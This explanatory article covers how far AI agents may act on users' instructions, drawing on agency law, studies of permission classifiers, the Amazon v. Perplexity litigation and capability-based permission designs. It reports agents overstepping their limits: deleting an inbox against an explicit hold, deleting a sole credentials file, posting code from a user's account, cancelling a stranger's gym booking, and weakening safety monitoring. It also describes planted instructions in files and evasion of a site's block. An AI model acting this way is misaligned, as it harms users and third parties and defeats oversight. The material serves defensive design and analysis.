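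### What agency law lets an agent infer

Agency law has long dealt with instructions whose verbs leave the covered actions open. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The scope of that authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding what to do.

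Open Casebook, a source of legal teaching materials, illustrates the rule with a car repair. If you ask a mechanic to fix your brakes, you don't have to separately authorize the use of a half-inch socket, but you haven't authorized a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts falls in between, and a sensible mechanic might order a cheap part but phone you about an expensive one.

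By this test, Maya's agent may read every row, because it can't clean up the list otherwise. It may also save a copy first, since that is incidental to the task. The task doesn't require emailing every supplier to ask whether it is still in business, and Maya would probably be startled if the agent did so, even though it might produce a better list. Whether the agent may delete rows depends on what it could reasonably take her to want. A human assistant might know that the department keeps old suppliers for its auditors, but the agent has that information only if someone has put it in its context or somewhere it looks.

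Agency law applies here only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority to the problem of building AI systems that must work from imperfectly specified objectives.

The analogy is weakest at the word "necessary", because a language model can argue plausibly that almost any step is necessary. An AI agent whose own credentials fail, for instance, can describe searching for someone else's as the only way to finish. The law can rely on an agent's reasonable understanding partly because a court can examine it afterwards. An AI agent that deletes files in seconds needs a check beforehand, preferably one that doesn't depend on its own account of what the task requires.

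### How often agents go too far

In one test task, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent posted a reply from the user's account, publishing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. The user had authorized it to read the forum but not to post there.

This task comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, an October study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina. They collected 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks, covering areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. For each task they specified three things:

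- the user's instruction
- the criteria for completing it
- one or more actions that the instruction did not authorize

A run counted as overstepping if the agent took any of the unauthorized actions, whether or not further harm followed. By design, the test environment did not block those actions, so the study measured whether agents stayed within their instructions when nothing else restrained them.

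The researchers ran every task in three harnesses with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep less often.

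In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5 per cent of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent of the time when somebody had planted malicious text. Tracing where a web address came from would not prevent much of the overstepping, because nobody is trying to deceive the agent in the ordinary cases.

The 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers based the tasks on cases that had already gone wrong. It may also miss some oversteps, since they counted only the actions on their lists. *SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical 19.51 per cent for coding tasks, but it also used scenarios meant to elicit overreach, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

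Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example close to Maya's in *Overeager Coding Agents*. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a file called .env.old, which is the only copy of the company's production credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted .env.old. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

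In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its own agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### When the user's wording lifts a block

Claude Code's auto mode makes the wording of an instruction part of the permission system. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands and file edits. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions in later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

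The harness first applies any rules the user has set for particular commands, then lets the agent read files and make most edits in the project folder without review. It sends all other actions to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and reasons at length only about the actions this first step flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

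Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out four levels of precedence for the classifier's decision:

1. Hard denials block an action regardless of what the user has asked for.
2. Soft denials block other destructive actions, but something at the next two levels can lift them.
3. Allow rules are exceptions to soft denials, written in advance.
4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft denial, if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action.

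Anthropic illustrates the fourth level with a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a shared code repository and can erase other people's work. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The built-in rule requires the user to name both the destructive operation and its target.

The classifier's instructions are stricter than the law of agency, because whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that law, a force-push might well be incidental to cleaning up a repository, and a human programmer might reasonably think so. In practice, the stricter rule applies only to actions that would otherwise be blocked, so the agent can still take many harmless steps that nobody mentioned.

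How much the user has to name depends on what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives several examples:

- To copy material from a sensitive store, such as a folder of login keys, into a shared repository, she must name both the source and the destination.
- If a change would send secrets out of the repository when it later runs, she must name that effect. Asking the agent to save or upload the change is not enough.
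- If the agent wants to delete a folder whose path the classifier can't determine, she can clear the block by giving the exact path. The agent can also clear it by writing the path into the command, though the other deletion rules still apply.

Rules like these would block an agent from deleting spreadsheet rows if Maya had said only "Clean up this list". They would not block the deletion if she had said "Delete every supplier on this list with no order since 2023", because that instruction specifies the operation and the rows.

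A user can't lift a hard denial, however she words her request. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own hard denials, but they write them in English, and the classifier, which is a language model, may misread them. For a firmer limit, Claude Code has separate deny rules. Ordinary software checks each tool call against these rules before the classifier runs, and neither the classifier nor the user's request can override them.

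The system therefore puts a lot of weight on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the user's input contained the instruction for the call. A system that respects explicit requests ought to behave this way if the user wrote the request. But if she pasted it from someone else's email, that person's wording can get an action allowed that the system would otherwise block.

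### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the tools' outputs and everything the agent wrote about its own actions.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something might claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent, and the classifier could accept the claim without checking it. Without those explanations, the classifier has to judge the deletion from the command and what the user said. Anthropic also removes tool results, which keeps instructions planted in web pages and files away from the classifier.

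Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it received the agent's explanations and tool results as well, it caught less overreach. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of the request.

If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. It also can't check who owns the job. Anthropic accepts these drawbacks because the arrangement protects against planted text.

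### How often the classifier misjudges consent

In March 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation of auto mode using 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. Auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary calls and allowed nine of the 52 overreaching actions, or 17 per cent. Because the sample of overreaching actions is small, the true share allowed could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent.

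In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), which doesn't mention a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed this without causing more problems than it solved.

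In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests designed to expose this weakness. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 37 per cent of all changes were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70 per cent of those that were out of scope and blocked 32 per cent of those that were in scope. The researchers attribute the gap between 81 and 17 per cent to the different kind of work.

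*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of the same 128 requests on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones, although the samples were small.

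Of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The researchers' answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A careful human reviewer with the same information would not have known the rule either, though she might have asked.

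Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a certain user and a certain component. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
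|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier figures because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. Stronger models did not produce a comparable improvement. When the agents themselves received the scope statements and started the tasks over, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

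Codex still sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the change was small or reversible. A checker that reads only commands also still can't apply a rule about ownership when the command contains only a job number. In the same test across several models, checkers given the scope but not the tool results missed 60 per cent of the out-of-scope job cancellations. Adding the tool results cut this to 4 per cent. This is evidence against withholding tool results, but Anthropic withholds them to guard against text planted to mislead the checker, and the experiment did not include such text.

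The scope statements were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. Statements written by users would often be incomplete and incorrect. For example, Maya may not think of the auditors until the rows are gone.

### The inbox that an agent began to empty

A stated limit also helps only while it remains in the agent's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real one it started deleting messages. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that she told it from her phone to stop, it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

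Yue had named the object and the action she wanted, and had told the agent not to act without her approval. The agent probably violated that instruction because her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was lost when the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's context. When she asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That seems to contradict this explanation, but her question may have reminded the agent of the instruction.

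Claude Code can also lose a restriction when the conversation is condensed. If a user says "don't push until I review", a classifier blocks uploads until she lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that she has finished. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation at every check, so it can't enforce one that condensing has removed. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule. For Yue, a read-only email credential would have given the same guarantee.

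### The cost of asking

An agent could avoid guessing which actions an instruction covers by asking before it acts. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement, since the agents chose when to ask. Unlike real users, the simulated user was also always available and always refused unauthorized proposals.

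In March Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. The rate alone proves little because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people notice the harmful ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was studying. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after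 50 or more prompts.

The difference is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if prompts wear people down. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own work to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned this study and ran the March evaluation, and both concern its own product. The company does not claim that the classifier eliminates risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

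Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Asking for permission for everything may therefore protect less than asking rarely.

The 89 per cent and the 54 to 93 per cent measure different abilities. The testers' prompts contained commands that were dangerous no matter who asked for them, and a classifier can recognize them from the command alone. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, many of the out-of-scope commands would have been fine if the user had wanted them. Only the user knew that, so a better classifier could not have supplied the missing information. It makes sense to leave the first kind of command to software and save the user's attention for the second.

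Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts, which suggests that agents should ask fewer questions about larger decisions. Some of those rejections are surely about software design rather than permissions, but they show that people do read plans. Auto mode reduces interruptions further and also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which suits routine programming better than a request to "clean up" something.

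If Maya had to name every act and object in advance, she would have to work out the whole job herself, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Her agent could sort the list and mark likely duplicates without asking, provided it kept a copy. It could then show her the fourteen suppliers it proposed to delete and ask once for approval. Her "yes" would cover only deleting those fourteen rows, which is much more specific than anything she would have typed at the start.

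## When the resource belongs to someone else

Maya could approve the deletion of those fourteen rows because the list belonged to her own department. She could not have approved deletions from the other department's list, even if the agent had asked her. Property law has a maxim for this, *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody gives what they don't have). Bucci and colleagues apply the same rule to software: "you can never delegate a permission you don't have." In their model, an owner passes some of her permissions to one person, who can pass some of his to another, and nobody can pass on more than they received. The owner must trust whatever component checks this chain. The agent's harness can run a check too, but only to save time on requests that the owner's system would refuse anyway.

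The rule is easy to apply to someone who has no right to a resource, but more often people have a limited right to something they don't own. Maya may have an account with an online shop, or a colleague may have let her edit his price list. She may change a price on that list herself, but that doesn't mean she may have a program do it, just as a gym membership doesn't let her send her brother in her place. The right to do something is separate from the right to appoint a substitute, and owners who grant the first often don't mention the second.

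### A shopping agent in a customer's account

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been fighting over this question in court since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find products on Amazon and buy them through the customer's account. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Comet runs on the customer's computer, while the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

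Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the store. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Comet's did not show that an agent was at work, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper. The companies dispute whether Perplexity altered the string on purpose. Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On October 31, Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop (Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025)), and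 it then sued.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main US law against hacking, and under a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

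Perplexity replied that it had never accessed Amazon's computers. It said that Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer, and that Perplexity received only screenshots from there. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has entered Amazon's systems. On this view, the Assistant has no intentions apart from what its user tells it to do.

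Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, while the Assistant navigates them by itself, directed by Perplexity's servers. Perplexity had written that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Amazon argued that the shopper was in effect Perplexity's. The complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025), called this conduct a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

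### What earlier cases said about consent

Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its members' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional invitations to their friends. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter demanding that it stop, and blocked its network addresses, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses.

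The court held that the members' permission was enough until the letter arrived, because until then Power Ventures could reasonably have thought that this permission covered access to Facebook's computers. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the holding, a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their logins. The judges compared this to borrowing a friend's key to get her jewellery from a safe-deposit box. If you turn up at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can ban you from the building, and having the key doesn't entitle you to come back in.

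Power Ventures would not have been liable just for breaking a website's terms of use or for getting around a block on its own network address. A blocked visitor may not know about the block or may think it was meant for someone else, but Facebook's letter made its objection unmistakable.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to a licence plate database to look up a plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into that part of the computer and his improper purpose did not matter under this law. The Court left undecided whether only a technical barrier can limit access or whether a contract or written policy can too. The case involved only permission from the database's side, so it did not address a customer's consent.

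This part of the law therefore has little bearing on mistakes like the deletion of Maya's rows, where the agent used the service account's valid access for the wrong purpose. In the Amazon case, the judges drew on *Van Buren* for the narrower point that accessing a computer means entering the system itself or a part of it, such as a folder.

### Who was at the door

In March 2026 the district court issued an order temporarily barring Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered the accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", which is the reasoning of *Power Ventures*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold a week later, so it never took effect.

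At the hearing in June, according to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one might see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On August 4 the court lifted the order, using a different analogy. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The question was therefore whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's servers. The court found that, on the facts presented, the customer had entered them with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

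The court had two further reasons. The act is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. Also, if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for shopping with Comet. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It included the complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

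Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on AI agents under the act. Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not have to decide whose permission counts. Smith observed that *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers. He did not question the case's rule that an owner's objection overrides a user's consent. An agent that runs in a data centre and logs in to Amazon from there would resemble Power Ventures more than Comet does. The legal result could then depend on where the software runs, which makes little difference to the customer or the shop.

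Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses the company of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint relies on contract law, a route Smith had left open in a footnote saying that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind the customer who agreed to them, and since the court held that she is the one who enters the store, she may also be the one who breaches them.

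Amazon has also gone back to technical barriers. In September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse shopping saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Meta says Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. That would protect the password from leaking, but the agent could still do everything the login allows.

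### Why banks are turning agents away

American banks have taken the same position as Amazon, with more at stake. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of October 22, that large banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley had begun to block them, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. In most cases the customer had willingly given the agent her login, even though most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves.

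Bank executives fear what an agent might do if it can make purchases or move money. Many banks also can't tell whether account activity follows the customer's instructions. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorized one. Some agents had phoned call centres, apparently on their own initiative. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, mentions one that called a bank, without authorization, to file a complaint.

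The Axios account rests largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The account is therefore better evidence of what the banks are doing than of how often agents misbehave. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were "in no way cyberattacks". He is right about the consent, but that answers only part of the banks' complaint, because a bank that can't tell an agent the customer authorized from a thief with the same password has a problem even if every customer so far has consented.

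Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding people to pass on their permissions makes matters worse. A customer can always hand over her password or relay the agent's requests herself, and either way the owner's records no longer show who did what. This fits well with the experience of banks, whose customers may hand over their passwords when they want help with their finances and can't grant narrower access.

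Most banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already give such access to budgeting apps like Quicken. Here the bank, as owner, attenuates the agent's authority, and if it issues a separate credential for this access, it can also recognize the agent. An agent with read-only access can warn a customer about a bill but can't pay it. To pay the bill, the agent must be able to move money, and Bucci and colleagues point out that it could then also put her savings into a risky venture. The bank would need to offer something in between, such as permission to pay one named electricity company up to a fixed amount.

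### The user's instrument or a separate visitor

Both disputes stem from a disagreement about what an agent is. One view is that an agent is a tool, like a browser or a screen reader, and has the same rights as its user on any site. The other is that a site owner who lets a person in has not also let in her software, and may set separate terms for it.

| Resource | If the agent is the user's instrument | If owners may set separate terms |
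|---|---|---|
| Public web page | The agent may read what any visitor may read | The owner may exclude agents or restrict how they visit |
| Logged-in account | The agent may do whatever the customer may do there | The agent needs the owner's agreement as well as the customer's |
| File shared with the user | An editor's agent may edit | An editor's agent may edit only if the owner accepts agents |

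The instrument view is most persuasive for public pages. If owners could choose their visitors' software, a shop could ban any tool that compares its prices with a competitor's. In *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to collect information. EFF, a digital rights group that also supported Perplexity, welcomed the August ruling as legally and technically correct. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Perplexity's complaint about the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon's customers would like to avoid.

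But the comparison with a browser assumes that the tool does only what its user directs. An agent chooses many of its own steps and may even decide which product to buy, so an owner may have to deal with actions that no customer chose. Amazon compares the situation to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. A restaurant might refuse because it expects the food to arrive cold and customers to be angry.

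Owners can also use such terms to protect their business. Amazon sells AI agents itself, and one of its objections to Muse is that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages. A bank's fear of unwanted transfers is a better reason to exclude an agent than a shop's wish to show its own recommendations, but an owner may have the right to refuse an agent even without a good reason.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would leave customers free to use them and let owners see what is happening, but it would also make the agents easy to block. Smith put Perplexity's decision not to announce the Assistant at the core of the dispute. The requirement would work as a compromise only if owners also accepted some limit on which agents they block, and Amazon and Perplexity have not agreed on one.

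A shared file is simpler in one respect, because the people sharing it usually know each other or work for the same company. If Maya's colleague gave her editing rights so that she could correct her own department's prices, he probably wouldn't mind her agent correcting one, but he might mind a good deal if it reformatted the whole list overnight. The instrument view doesn't settle this, since he might also have minded Maya doing it by hand.

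### A place in a gym class

In a case from August 2026, an agent went beyond what either view would allow. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* retells it from ABC News. An Australian identified only as Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked his assistant, OpenClaw running on a Claude model, to move him up. The agent found an interface in the gym's booking system that, it told him, did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, the system returned an error.

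Andrew had named the goal and the site, and as a customer he could presumably have cancelled his own place, but he had no right to cancel anyone else's. Implied authority covers steps that serve the user's purpose, and removing the person in first place did serve it, but Andrew could not have authorized that step even with an explicit instruction. The agent had only his rights if it was his instrument, and if the gym could set terms for agents, it had certainly not invited them to remove other people.

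The gym's software let anyone who found the interface cancel any booking, so a harness that checked only whether a request would succeed would have allowed the cancellation. Limiting the agent to Andrew's permissions in that software would not have helped either, because he could cancel any booking too. The agent had to notice that the reservation belonged to someone else. Its apology suggests that it still hadn't quite noticed this, since it regretted running the test live instead of as a "dry-run".

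It is also unclear who should answer for the lost place. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that software can't be liable because it is not a legal person. That leaves Andrew, the gym, OpenClaw's developers and the company behind the model. A court that applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would treat Andrew as the one who accessed the gym's system, but he didn't intend what happened there. Some US lawmakers are trying to settle who is liable in such cases. Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

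### What evidence of entitlement an agent can check

Before acting on something that may not be the user's, an agent can look for an ownership record. A file's details usually name an owner, and a booking names the person who made it. In the gym's system, another person's name on the reservation should have been enough to stop the agent. Such records are better evidence that something isn't the user's than that she may do as she likes with it. The listed owner of a spreadsheet may be a creator who has since left the company, or the service account the agent runs under. A customer's order history on Amazon's servers has two owners to consider, the customer and Amazon.

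Sharing settings are closer to what the agent needs, because they list what each person may do. If the price list shows Maya as an editor, somebody with control over it gave her that permission, but the setting doesn't record why. Bucci and colleagues give the example of Alice, who lets Carol read a file because Bob asked her to. The log records Alice's change but not Bob's request, so if Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible. A setting can also be a mistake, or broader than anybody needed, as with the gym's interface, which in effect made everybody an editor.

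Posted terms can state rules that a setting can't express, such as a ban on agents entering accounts. An agent should treat prohibitions and permissions on a web page differently, because a stranger could have planted either one. A false prohibition loses the agent some time, while a false permission may lead it to do something it has no right to do. The agent can therefore act on prohibitions fairly freely, as Claude Opus 4.7 mostly did when a notice said that access was not permitted, but it needs better evidence before relying on a permission. The absence of a notice doesn't show whether access is allowed. Terms may also go beyond what the law would enforce, and an agent is poorly placed to judge when they do.

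The agent can also ask the user, who knows things that no record contains, such as what her colleague said when he shared the list. Andrew might well have refused if the agent had asked him whether to cancel another member's place. But a user can be mistaken about her rights, or lie about them. The agent can learn from her answer what she wants and believes, but her answer can't create a right that she lacks. The agent should therefore mention the owner when it asks. If it says to Maya, "This list belongs to Purchasing. Have they agreed to this?", she may go and find out, whereas "Shall I delete these rows?" draws her attention to the rows.

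If these checks leave doubt, the agent can ask the owner, who for the other department's supplier list is the person named in the file's details. But a reply may take a day, and a shop with millions of customers can't answer such messages one by one. Bucci and colleagues propose that the owner's system require proof that the request is authorized, instead of proof of who is making it. The agent would include in its request the chain of permissions that leads back to the owner.

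## Agent designs in which a reference carries its own permission

A capability can supply the proof of permission that an owner's system would need, and several groups designed agent systems around this idea in 2026. In the safest version, the model gets only a handle, a short label such as `sheet-1`, and the harness stores the matching permission where the model can't read or change it.

### From a click to a handle

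The general mechanism has seven steps. They come from several published designs, none of which includes all of them.

1. The user selects a resource, for example by clicking on it in a picker, and describes the task.
2. The harness asks the service what this user may do to that resource. It takes her identity from her login session.
3. The harness issues a capability limited to that resource, certain actions, this task and a short time. The capability can't include any action that the user herself lacks.
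4. The harness keeps the capability and puts only the handle in the model's context.
5. The model writes a tool call that contains the handle instead of a file path. A gate looks up the capability and either runs the call or refuses it.
6. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the harness gives the sub-agent an attenuated copy with its own handle.
7. When the task ends, or the user cancels it, the harness revokes the capability and every copy.

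A handle is safer in a model's context than a secret link, because the gate accepts it only from the agent and session it belongs to. A stranger who finds it in a log can't use it. *CapSeal* (2026) similarly lets an agent use passwords and keys without receiving their text. If PocketOS had stored its Railway token this way, the agent would not have found a token it could copy.

Semgrep, a code-scanning software company, published a similar proposal, *Security Like It's 1977*, in January 2026. In its example, a user wants a summary of some quarterly reports, and the agent requests permission to read one folder for five minutes. One report contains a planted instruction to delete all files. The server refuses the deletion because the agent has no capability for it.

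Semgrep has the agent request its own capabilities, however, so the user's selection doesn't directly grant them. Its tool calls still contain both a file path and a capability identifier, and the server checks that the two match. During the planned transition, a call without a capability would fall back on ambient authority, so planted text could succeed by getting the agent to omit the capability.

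### Where Maya's request stops

Suppose Maya again pastes the link to the other department's list and writes, "Clean up the supplier list at this link and remove the old entries." The harness finds the file and checks Maya's permissions with the spreadsheet service. She may read the file but not edit it, so the harness issues a capability to read that one workbook until the task ends, regardless of the service account's editing rights.

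The model can now read the rows and identify suppliers that look out of date. If it writes a call to delete them, the gate blocks the call before it reaches the spreadsheet service. The harness already had the information to predict this at step 3, so it should tell Maya before the model starts: "You can view this list but not change it. It belongs to Purchasing. The agent can make a separate list of entries that look out of date, for you to send to Purchasing."

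If the list belonged to her own department, the harness could first give the agent a capability to read and sort it. Once she approved the fourteen deletions, the harness could issue a second one to delete only those rows. The second capability would need to identify the rows by something permanent, since row numbers change when the agent sorts the list.

### Names that remain names

Endo, an open-source framework for running JavaScript programs, is a strict capability system. Code in Endo starts without access to the disk or the network and can use only the objects that other code has passed to it.

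Most agent designs tie permission to references more loosely. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, a permission layer for coding agents. The harness keeps a table of permissions for each agent and allows a call if any of them covers it. They say CapScope is not an object-capability system, because the model still names files and commands as text.

This resembles the program that tries every key until one works, which Miller and colleagues warned could still become a confused deputy. Trying every key does little harm when all the permissions come from one user for one task. But if Maya's agent also held Purchasing's permission to add suppliers overnight, the gate would accept that permission when Maya asked to add a supplier. A handle avoids this by specifying which permission the call uses.

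### AGENTCAP: a token for each call

AGENTCAP issues a new permission for every tool call. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe it, the model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token. A separate gateway then checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining uses, and whether it matches the agent, action and resource, before it forwards the call. The token has thirteen fields:

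τ = ⟨*j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ*⟩

- *j* identifies the token, and *ρ* points to the audit record of the decision to issue it.
- *u* and *s* are the agent and the session.
- *a*, *r* and *i* are the action, the resource and the declared intent.
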